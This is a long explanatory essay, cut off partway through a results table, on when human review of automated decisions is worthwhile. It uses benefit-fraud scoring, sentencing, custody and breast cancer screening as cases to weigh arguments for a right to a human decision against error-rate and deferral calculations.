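# When a human in the loop is appropriate for AI decisions, and how systems now in use compare

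## How a decision system works and what its human reviewer can decide

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before an automated decision can take effect. Welfare agencies, banks, employers and hospitals all use software to sort people's cases, and a common response to concern about errors is to have a member of staff review the output before it affects anyone. The term "loop" has long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons, and the idea behind it has since entered European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and its AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

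A decision system here means software, and the staff and rules around it, that together turn data about a case into a decision. The reviewer is the person who sees the system's output on a single case and can affect its outcome. How much influence the reviewer has varies a great deal.

### One claim, from data to payment

Nina, an invented claimant, cleans offices and receives a monthly benefit that shrinks as her earnings grow. In March she declares £600 of pay. The agency also receives payroll records from employers, which list her March pay as £940. Her file shows a new bank account and two addresses in a year. People have already decided which records to collect, how often to update them, and whether to ask a claimant about a mismatch before using it against her.

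A statistical model turns the data into a score. The agency chose to train it on old claims that staff had marked as fraudulent or honest. Nina's claim scores 0.83. If the model is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 claims with that score are fraudulent and 17 are honest, but the score doesn't show which kind Nina's is.

The system then compares the score with a threshold, above or below which it recommends or takes an action. The agency's managers have set the threshold at 0.70. Nina's claim goes to a caseworker's queue with the note "possible fraud", while the agency pays a claim that scores 0.69 without anyone looking at it. The caseworker opens Nina's file and can phone her and write to the employer before approving or refusing the payment. If the caseworker refuses, Nina can appeal to a different officer. Of all the people whose decisions affect the claim, only the caseworker and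 the appeal officer decide anything about Nina in particular.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a system close to this one. It checks requests for advances from new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, who need money before their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model uses claim data to estimate in real time the probability that a request is fraudulent. The barristers' magazine Counsel explains that requests above a threshold go to staff. An employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request, and the claimant can appeal in the usual way.

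DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The model accounts for few refusals by comparison. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's permanent secretary, said staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

### Gates and switches

An agency could give the caseworker who reviews a claim either of two roles, even with the same screen and staff. In one design, the software can only propose a refusal, and the claim stays open until the caseworker signs. In the other, the software refuses the claim after fourteen days unless the caseworker steps in.

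In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate these designs by a causal test. A person is in the loop, a role they call a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, which they call a switch, if the process produces a decision by default but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override it. If every caseworker at Nina's agency were off sick for a month, no refusals would go out if their role was a gate, but all of them would if it was a switch.

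Scales that rank systems by degree of automation tend to obscure the difference between requiring a human's approval and allowing a veto. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer that acts once a human approves is at level 5, and one that gives a human limited time to veto is at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between the two. When reviewers fall behind, a system that requires approval delays its decisions, while one that allows a veto carries them out when the time runs out.

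A flag can also take effect before anyone reviews it. Big Issue, a British magazine, reported that DWP had stopped automatically suspending claims. The charity Turn2us welcomed the change and wanted it made permanent. When a system suspends a claim before review, the reviewer can decide whether to restart payments, but the claimant has already gone without the money.

Suppose that the caseworker signs 200 refusals a day and has not withheld a signature all year. Under the causal test she is still a gate, because no refusal takes effect without her signature, however little thought she gives it. One could object that a signature nobody ever withholds is just another automated step. Baum and Laux largely accept this objection. On their account, a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight, and a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people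 better.

An auditor can tell from the workflow whether a signature is necessary, but needs evidence about time, training and outcomes to find out whether anyone thinks before signing. Keeping the two questions separate is therefore useful in practice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has a different emphasis. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Both descriptions fit the caseworker with her 200 signatures. A claimant who knows only that a system has a human in the loop therefore knows very little about the quality of the review.

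The test can also give different results for different parts of one system. DWP describes its safeguard as "always a human intervention and decision". This is right for requests that the model flags, where the employee is a gate. But *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's July fairness assessment, also mentions requests "approved automatically". The median delay was zero days for requests that no fraud control picked out. No person reviews the automatic approvals before they are made. The automated step can approve requests but not refuse them, so few claimants will complain about it, though any fraud it misses costs public money.

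### The questions a reviewer may face

The caseworker with Nina's file might have to answer any of several questions, and they call for different evidence.

The narrowest question a reviewer can decide is whether the output is correct. In Nina's case, the caseworker would check whether the payroll record belongs to her and whether it exceeds what she declared. EDPS notes that in traffic enforcement, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving can take less time than judging whether it shows an infraction. A label like "person driving" is easy to check, but a score of 0.83 is not, because Nina could receive that score and still be honest. The caseworker can instead check the record used to produce the score and the recommendation based on it.

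An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it, and experiments have found it even in experienced radiologists. DWP tries to limit this bias by not showing the employee who handles a flagged request its risk rating or telling them that a model referred it. Employees may still find a request suspicious simply because it was sent for checking, so the department mixes in control cases, including a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk.

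Often the caseworker has to establish the facts. Say the extra £340 was holiday pay from a job Nina left in January. The agency's data doesn't show this, so the caseworker learns it by asking. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an income consultant in Rotterdam investigates and then determines whether a job seeker received benefits lawfully. For a reviewer with that task, the score is little more than a reason to start investigating. A reviewer who has only the data the model had, and no time to make a phone call, cannot do this job.

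Some rules also set vague standards. Nina's agency requires claimants to report a change in earnings "within a reasonable time", and Nina reported hers five weeks late, after a stay in hospital. She and the agency may agree on every date and still disagree about whether she complied, and more data will not settle that. Somebody has to decide what "reasonable" means for someone in hospital, and give reasons.

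Some systems decide certain cases and pass the rest to a person without a recommendation, a design called deferral. EDPS suggests that welfare software should defer when income records conflict with declared income, as in Nina's case, or when a claimant has undocumented hardship. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferral from error detection, in which a person looks for faults in an output and decides whether to override it. A caseworker who receives a deferred claim must reach her own decision without a recommendation from the system. The difficulty is that the software must recognise the cases it cannot handle. EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed, particularly if its designers built no way for it to hand cases over.

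The refusal stands unless Nina appeals, in which case the officer decides whether to uphold it. The officer may have better evidence than the caseworker did, since Nina now knows that something went wrong and can send in the payslip. But she has already gone without the money, and claimants who do not appeal get no second review.

Whatever question the reviewer faces, she needs the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. Review under those conditions is meaningful review, which lawmakers and courts have tried to define in different ways.

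### What others settle first

By the time a file reaches a reviewer, other people have settled much of the outcome, partly by choosing what to predict. Nina's agency wants to predict fraud, but its records contain only what staff concluded about past claims. DWP also trains its model on past outcomes, and it counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the payment. The reviewers' own decisions are therefore used to measure the accuracy of the model that sends them cases. If they refused every case they received, the model would look very accurate, which is another reason to hide the scores and mix in control cases.

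Amsterdam's model for welfare applications instead predicted "investigation worthiness", using 15 features of an applicant's behaviour and circumstances, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. An employee still decided whether to investigate, with support from the algorithm, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. An application can merit investigation and still turn out to be in order, so a reviewer would have been wrong to treat a high score as a finding of fraud.

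The threshold matters at least as much, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose Nina's agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Fraudulent claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold catches 60 more frauds, but it also puts 40 more honest people under suspicion and doubles the caseworkers' load. That choice doesn't depend on any fact about Nina, and her caseworker can't undo it. At a threshold of 0.70, the caseworker can clear the 20 honest claimants who were flagged, but she never sees the 120 missed frauds. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests shows the department some of what its model misses.

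Rotterdam selected people for investigation by rank instead of by a fixed cutoff score. Between 2017 and 2021, its model used 315 inputs per person to produce a score between 0 and 1. Officials then ranked every benefit recipient in the city and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, Lighthouse Reports found. A person's referral therefore depended on how everyone else scored, and the city would refer the same share of people however honest they were.

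Managers also decide which checks to keep. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because data falsely showed that they had emigrated. It had removed a check against payroll records, according to a National Audit Office report covered in Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. That check might have shown that a parent was still working in Britain.

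Some faults do not show up in any single case file. DWP's fairness assessment found that its model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, with no significant difference in refusals. Staff presumably corrected many of these cases one by one, but the review typically delayed the claimant by a day. The pattern emerged only from a year's worth of referrals, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

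Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs. Institutional oversight is broader still and covers control over whether and how an organisation may use a system.

Official statements about human decisions may apply to only some of these stages. In October 2026, DWP told Parliament that it does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible because a review is not yet a fraud investigation. But choosing whose claim to review is also a decision, and the model plays a large part in it in such a system.

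People who agree on how these systems work still disagree about what the reviewer is for. Some believe that when a decision has important consequences for a person, the institution owes that person a human decision-maker, even if a machine would make fewer errors. Others believe that decisions should be made by whoever makes the fewest and least harmful errors, whether that is a person, a machine or both together, and that only measurement can show which it is. A third group considers human review a false safeguard because reviewers seldom correct the system, but their presence makes it look legitimate and they are left to take the blame.

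## The view that people are owed a human decision

A court that convicts a guilty man without a trial reaches the right verdict but still wrongs him. People who believe in a right to a human decision think Nina's agency could wrong her in a similar way. Suppose the agency's software wrongly refuses 2 in every 100 honest claims, and its caseworkers wrongly refuse 4. A defender of the right can accept both figures and still hold that the agency wrongs Nina if software alone refuses her claim, because it owes her a decision that is made by a person as well as correct.

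People shape every AI system before it reaches a case, so a right to a human decision has to be narrower than it sounds. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the right means something only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified someone. Defenders give several reasons why an institution might owe people that, and each reason applies to different decisions and requires something different of the reviewer.

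### Cases that no rule foresaw

Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) discusses what he calls individual justice, the ideal that an institution should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A statistical model generalises by design, since it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features. Binns concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), traces the ideal to Aristotle, who thought nobody could make general statements about human behaviour that were always right.

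More data doesn't solve the problem. Nina's agency could add a field for hospital stays, but the model would still treat her as a member of a group, now the smaller group of people with her earnings, her five-week delay and a hospital stay. Another claimant may be late because the agency's letters went to a violent former partner, and no field exists for that.

This argument applies to decisions in which the decision-maker may consider facts that nobody listed in advance. One example is deciding whether Nina reported her earnings "within a reasonable time". The reviewer has to look beyond the model's data and be free to let an unusual circumstance affect the decision. Binns warns that individual attention can conflict with treating like cases alike, and that an institution may give some people more of it than others.

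Language models have also weakened part of the argument. Binns's 2019 paper concerns models that use a limited range of inputs, but a language model can read Nina's letter about the hospital. Defenders of the view can no longer assume that the system never receives the unusual fact. They have to argue that weighing a new fact on its merits differs from comparing it with past examples, and that the difference matters to Nina even when the result is the same.

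Huq adds that officials generalise too, and that a machine can receive evidence about an individual. But he finds one important difference between kinds of evidence. For example, a laptop's screensaver might be blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been red.

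Huq thinks statistical guesses are acceptable for predictions but deter nobody when officials use them to assign responsibility for a past act, because people then face the same penalty whatever they do. He sees this as a problem for the state and doubts that it gives an individual grounds for complaint. But Nina seems to have grounds, because if the agency penalised her for fraud based on her 0.83 score, it would be relying on evidence that could have been the same had she been honest.

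### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a liberal democracy, those who judge should be vulnerable to judgement themselves. According to Frank Pasquale's 2019 review in the online journal Jotwell, they reason that citizens are collectively responsible for a democracy's judgements. A judge should therefore be able to tell a defendant that they both live under constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that either could have been in the other's place. Software cannot go to prison or go hungry, so it cannot be in the defendant's place.

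They value this role-reversibility even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Their model is the jury, whose members respond to a trial as fellow humans rather than as officials.

The argument fits criminal punishment best. Pasquale extends it to agencies that can take away benefits, since a human official can grasp what losing an income is like. It fits a bank's loan decisions less well, because a bank does not judge on behalf of the public. To explain what the human must do, Pasquale cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that the same person must hear and decide a case. Someone who gathers facts for a machine to rule on does not meet that standard.

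Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the aim is to make those in power take punishment seriously, legislators who are subject to the same AI judges might have reason enough to do so. Many human judges also have little in common with the people they sentence.

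In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) also argue for keeping human judges because role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and mercy cannot be automated even in principle. UConn Law's lecture summary *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

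Huq had already objected that nobody is entitled to mercy, which makes it a poor foundation for a right. A defender could answer that a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask someone who can grant one. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, see human discretion itself as a danger and argue that automated government can make people freer and more equal by reducing domination and hierarchy. Their objection is strong in a welfare office. Nina wants money the law already entitles her to, and she would rather not depend on a caseworker's goodwill to get it.

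### Dignity, reasons and an answer

The argument from dignity usually begins with Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. Defenders of a human decision add the more contentious premise that an institution also treats people as objects when it lets a calculation settle their liberty or livelihood.

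Huq doubts that people fare better in front of an official. The official may be a hurried stranger who airs their flaws, ranks them and dislikes them, and welfare claimants, who already face stigma, may prefer a machine. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. But those users chose a chatbot, and their comments show only how they felt, whereas dignity concerns how an institution may treat people, whether or not they mind.

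Huq has a stronger case when he objects that "dignity" is vague. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are somewhat more specific. They argue that decisions about human beings involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Their argument would cover decisions that condemn people, confine them or take away their livelihood, and it would require the reviewer to consider what the decision means for the person. But a reviewer could do this without communicating with the person at all, and a fuller account of respect includes giving people reasons and listening to their answer.

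Huq quotes two scholars in support of this view. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer says giving reasons is a way to show respect and open a conversation. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, thinks people need to explain and justify their actions, and that denying them the chance denies their self-worth. Huq also illustrates a practical reason with a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

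The argument from reasons covers any decision that depends on facts about a particular person, which makes it broader than the others. It doesn't extend to general rules, so Nina has no right to a personal hearing on the national benefit rate. The reviewer must tell her the actual grounds for the decision, consider her answer and be able to change the outcome. Nina also has to know there is something to challenge. Crick (2026) notes in *Human rights in the loop* that people may not know AI influenced a decision, and that a general description of the system may not help them contest it. Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI* an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process.

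*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the draft if she agreed with it. If she disagreed, she would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy, which gives her some reason to agree. The claimant would get a ruling with reasons either way, but they would not be the referee's own reasons unless she had weighed the evidence.

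A signature alone isn't enough under any of these arguments. A caseworker who signs 200 refusals a day doesn't look for unusual facts, take responsibility for a judgement, consider what each refusal means for the claimant or hear a reply. The view therefore requires more than most of the rules that cite it, including the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions.

### Huq's case against a general right

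Huq argues that adding a human decision can harm the people it is supposed to protect. He borrows the term "undue process" for procedure whose burdens outweigh its benefits. Review takes staff time, and reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them.

Huq's main example is American sentencing. He likens the federal sentencing guidelines to a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court stopped treating them as binding on judges. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

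Limiting review to people who object to a refusal has two problems. Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals, and some appellants will be lying. Suppose Nina's agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal, including 20 of the 50. An appeal officer who is right nine times in ten restores 18 honest claims but also grants 18 dishonest ones. The total number of errors is still 50, and the 30 honest claimants who never appealed still receive nothing.

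Some of those errors are worse than others. A welfare agency may reasonably prefer paying 18 dishonest claimants to leaving 18 honest ones without money. Huq answers that the money could have gone to someone in need, and that in a bail case the mistake could lead to a violent crime. The defence is stronger for Nina than for a defendant who may be dangerous.

Huq would rather put the effort into testing and improving the system. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the existing right has failed, whether it is meant to improve accuracy or protect dignity, and looks for other legal mechanisms to support human agency.

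This is a good answer to anyone who claims that human review always reduces errors, but it is less effective against people whose case never depended on errors. Huq notes that a mistake isn't automatically a wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those defendants have had a hearing, which Nina would not get. Huq replies that the state makes many decisions without giving reasons, and that a system's designers have already built reasons into it. Those reasons may justify the general rule, but the designers cannot respond to what Nina says about her own case.

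Huq's position is closer to that of the right's defenders than the title of his article suggests. He thinks machines are unsuitable, for the foreseeable future, for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, which he says include many questions in civil and criminal courts. He sees this as a limit of the technology that could change, whereas defenders of the right would want a human to decide even if the technology improved.

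### Delay and bias

A human decision can also wrong people by arriving late. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a speech, *What a Difference a Year Makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), that an AI could assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be more like two years. An injured person who needs the money may not feel respected if she has to wait that long.

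One answer is that people can waive the right to a human decision. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, would allow machine-made judicial decisions only with people's fully informed consent and after changes in the law. He also expects acceptance to become automatic as people find that machines are faster and cheaper. But consent means less when the alternative is a two-year wait for a human judge, and a government could get almost everyone to consent by underfunding its courts.

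Letting the machine decide first may work better. Vos accepts that a government might use AI to set someone's pension, because the person can still challenge the result before a human judge, whose decision is their last chance to assert their rights. Nina's agency could keep paying her until a caseworker has heard her and decided to refuse, so that the wait doesn't harm her. Software could still approve claims by itself, as it does with some advances at DWP.

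The objection that human judges are biased is harder for defenders to answer. They can correctly reply that a prejudiced judge also fails their test, because he isn't judging the individual in front of him, but this doesn't help a defendant whose only available human judge is prejudiced. If an institution can't provide a fair hearing within a reasonable time, defenders have to weigh the value of a human decision against the harm from bias or delay, and none of their arguments shows that the human decision should always win.

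### A tax bill and a custody dispute

A hypothetical tax exempts the first £10,000 of income and charges 20 percent on the rest, so someone who earned £30,000 owes £4,000. If everyone agrees on the £30,000, no judgment is needed. The rule makes the taxpayer's illness or bad luck irrelevant, and the calculation is the reason for the bill. Having a human repeat it would add only delay and a chance of error. Huq makes the same point about fixed rules generally, arguing that other facts cannot change the result once the law has listed the ones that count. But the taxpayer would need a hearing if she said that £5,000 of the total was a gift, because she would be disputing a fact.

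Two parents may both want their daughter to live with them. The father can keep her at her school, while the mother, who has done most of the caring, is moving 200 miles away for work. The court has to do what is best for the child, and it has no formula for weighing years of care against a change of school. Even if the parents agree on every fact, they still need someone to weigh the facts, explain the result and listen when one of them says something has been missed. Vos has said that people are unlikely ever to accept machine decisions about children's welfare, according to GB News' *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that attitudes could change, but a parent's claim to an answer doesn't depend on what most people would accept.

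Many decisions fall between these two. Vos cites French academics who consider assessing damages for an injury largely mechanical once a machine has access to all the relevant recent rulings, although it seems like a matter of judgement. Sentencing combines a prediction with a judgement. A model can estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone could safely remain in the community. The judge must also decide how much punishment the offence deserves, and records of later crimes cannot show whether that decision was right.

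## The view that measured performance should settle who decides

In the earlier example, the software at Nina's agency wrongly refused 2 in every 100 honest claims, and the caseworkers there wrongly refused 4. Someone who thinks measured performance should settle who decides would leave the decision to the software, unless the agency could show that adding a caseworker brought the figure below 2. On this view, nobody is entitled to a human reviewer, and an organisation should have one only where testing shows that review improves results.

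*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist checking its readings at the point of care. The software detected 87.2 percent of those who had the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't, which met targets set in advance. It still missed about one in eight people with the disease. On this view, whether that is acceptable depends on how many a specialist would have missed and how many of the patients would ever have seen a specialist.

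### Inconsistent judges

One well-known argument for relying less on human judgement is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price identical cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55 percent, several times what the company's executives had expected.

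Noise does as much damage as bias, or error in a consistent direction. Suppose an agency overpaid a claimant by £300. Three caseworkers in one office estimate the overpayment at £200, £300 and £400, while three in another office all estimate it at £380. The first office is right on average, and the second is always £80 too high. Kahneman and his co-authors measure overall error by averaging the squares of the individual errors, which gives 6,667 for the first office and 6,400 for the second, so the two are about equally bad. The first office's mistakes don't cancel out, because they happen to different claimants.

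An ordinary scoring model gives the same score for the same data, so a reviewer who can change the result reintroduces some of the noise. Kahneman and his co-authors don't conclude that software should replace people everywhere. Much of their book is about making human judgement more consistent, for example by having several people judge a case separately before they discuss it.

A faulty rule applied consistently will be wrong about everyone it applies to. An organisation also cannot assume that newer systems are consistent. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older language model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. When Yorke ran the same setup five times, 5.42 percent of the questions changed topic at least once. Eight different setups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2 to 70.3 percent, yet they disagreed on 24.3 percent of the questions.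 Two agencies could therefore buy the same model, test it properly and still treat the same claimant differently.

### When a review pays

Someone who wants to remove a reviewer needs more than evidence that people are noisy, because a noisy reviewer may still correct more errors than she makes. The condition for a worthwhile review is fairly simple. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and k the cost of one review. Reviewing a case has a probability of e × c of correcting an error and a probability of (1 − e) × f of creating one. Review therefore pays when:

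e × c × (loss per error) > (1 − e) × f × (loss per wrong override) + k

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases and a system that is wrong in 5 percent of them. Its reviewers correct 30 percent of the errors in the cases they review and wrongly overturn 3 percent of the correct outputs. Assume that missing an error is as bad as overturning a correct output, and that reviews cost nothing. The agency could also have its reviewers look only at the 1,000 cases in which the system is least certain, where it is wrong 30 percent of the time.

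| Policy | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Review all 10,000 cases | 150 | 285 | 635 |
| Review the 1,000 least certain | 90 | 21 | 431 |

Reviewing everything makes the results worse, even though these reviewers are ten times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a low rate of mistaken overrides still introduces more errors than the reviewers fix. With these reviewers, review improves the results only where the system is wrong in more than about 9 percent of cases. Cases that are hard for the software may well be hard for people too, but reviewing the 1,000 least certain cases would still improve the results if the reviewers corrected only 10 percent of the errors among them.

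The averages can also hide differences between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer corrects 50 percent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct outputs, while another corrects 10 percent and wrongly overturns 5 percent. Their averages are 30 percent and 3 percent, as in the table. If the first reviewed all 10,000 cases, she would correct 250 errors and create 95. The second would correct 50 and create 475. An agency that measured only the averages would conclude that it shouldn't review every case, even though having the first reviewer do so would reduce errors.

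Uncorrected errors and wrong overrides rarely do equal harm. If all 10,000 outputs are proposed refusals, an uncorrected error leaves an honest person without money, and a wrong override pays someone who isn't entitled to it. Reviewing everything prevents 150 uncorrected errors and adds 285 wrong overrides. An agency that considers the first twice as bad as the second should prefer it to reviewing nothing, since 150 × 2 is more than 285. No experiment can show whether the first is twice as bad, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about who should decide.

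The cost of review also matters. Reviewing the 1,000 least certain cases prevents a net 69 errors. At £20 a review, that is about £290 for each error prevented. The value of k should also include the harm to claimants who wait longer for an answer.

People who believe in a right to a human decision would object that this calculation leaves out the hearing itself. Subtracting a value for the hearing from k wouldn't satisfy them, because a large enough saving could still outweigh it. The calculation also requires each output to be right or wrong. That is true of a payroll match or a tumour, but much less clear for a custody decision or for whether Nina reported her earnings "within a reasonable time", so there is little performance to measure in those cases.

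### Choosing which cases to pass to a person

The gain in the example came from sending reviewers the right 1,000 cases, so deferral depends on a rule for choosing which cases to send. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces research on such rules to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow studied when a classifier should decline to answer.

Chow's reject rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with a fixed cost of declining to decide. Suppose a mistake costs £200 and passing a case to a caseworker costs £20. The model gives Nina's claim an 83 percent probability of being fraudulent. If the software refuses the claim, the 17 percent chance of a mistake has an expected cost of £34, so passing it to a caseworker is cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance of a mistake is 10 percent. The software therefore refuses claims with a fraud probability of 90 percent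 or more, pays those at 10 percent or less, and leaves the rest to a caseworker. If wrongly refusing an honest claimant costs £2,000, the software should refuse a claim without a caseworker only when the probability of fraud is at least 99 percent.

The rule's weakness is that it uses the same £20 figure for the caseworker's time and mistakes in every case, though caseworkers may be excellent at working out holiday pay and poor at spotting forged documents. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed learning to defer, which also takes account of how the person who receives the case is likely to decide it.

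Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises errors when all mistakes count equally. The system should defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If the model is 83 percent sure and caseworkers get 75 percent of similar cases right, the model should decide. If it is 92 percent sure but a caseworker who can phone the employer is right 97 percent of the time, it should defer, even though Chow's rule would have let it decide. Their method for training such a system has four steps:

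1. The developers collect past cases for which they know both the correct answer and what the person decided.
2. They add "defer" to the answers the model can give, alongside "pay" and "refuse".
3. During training, they reward the model for giving the correct answer a high score. On cases that the person got right, they also reward it for giving "defer" a high score.
4. For each new case, the system takes whichever option scores highest.

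Mozannar and Sontag show that training an ordinary model first and then comparing its confidence with the person's record can fail when the model is simple. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases fits neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. In a welfare office, this could send most claims to caseworkers, so the agency would need to add a penalty for each referral, which the method allows.

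A research team has tested a related approach on mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. According to RSNA, a society of radiologists, they used half the data to choose how uncertain the software had to be before a radiologist took over, and the other half to test that threshold. Together, the software and radiologists found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and would have recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 for more tests, about the same as two radiologists reading every image. The test used old images, so no radiologist changed her behaviour in response to the software.

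All these rules can miss errors because a system can be confident and wrong. In the worked example, 200 of the 500 errors were in the 9,000 cases that nobody reviewed. EDPS gives an extreme example from 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and crashed, killing someone. A system can't hand over control in response to an obstacle it hasn't detected.

A confidence score may also mean less than its users think. In Yorke's experiment, a rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have referred 0.9 percent of outputs under one setup and 41.0 percent under another. Yorke warns that these scores weren't calibrated probabilities of being correct. Agreement between setups didn't guarantee correctness either, since on 191 questions all eight chose the same topic and human coders had chosen a different one. A threshold that works in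 testing may also fail later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, in which the software wasn't used for patients' care. The researchers had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed too much from the earlier test data.

The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the confident cases, much as DWP has its staff review some low-risk requests. The sampled cases need a much more thorough investigation than a normal case gets, because ordinary review misses too many errors and wrongly overturns too many correct outputs. A sample of 450 of the 9,000 confident cases would contain about 10 errors. The reviewers in the example would find 3 of them and wrongly overturn about 13 correct outputs, so most of the 16 errors they reported would not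 be errors.

### A trial in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening suits this kind of measurement because biopsies and cancer registries eventually show who had cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara.

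The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They were also supposed to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

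*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for interval cancers and sensitivity. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, usually before the next round. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

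| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
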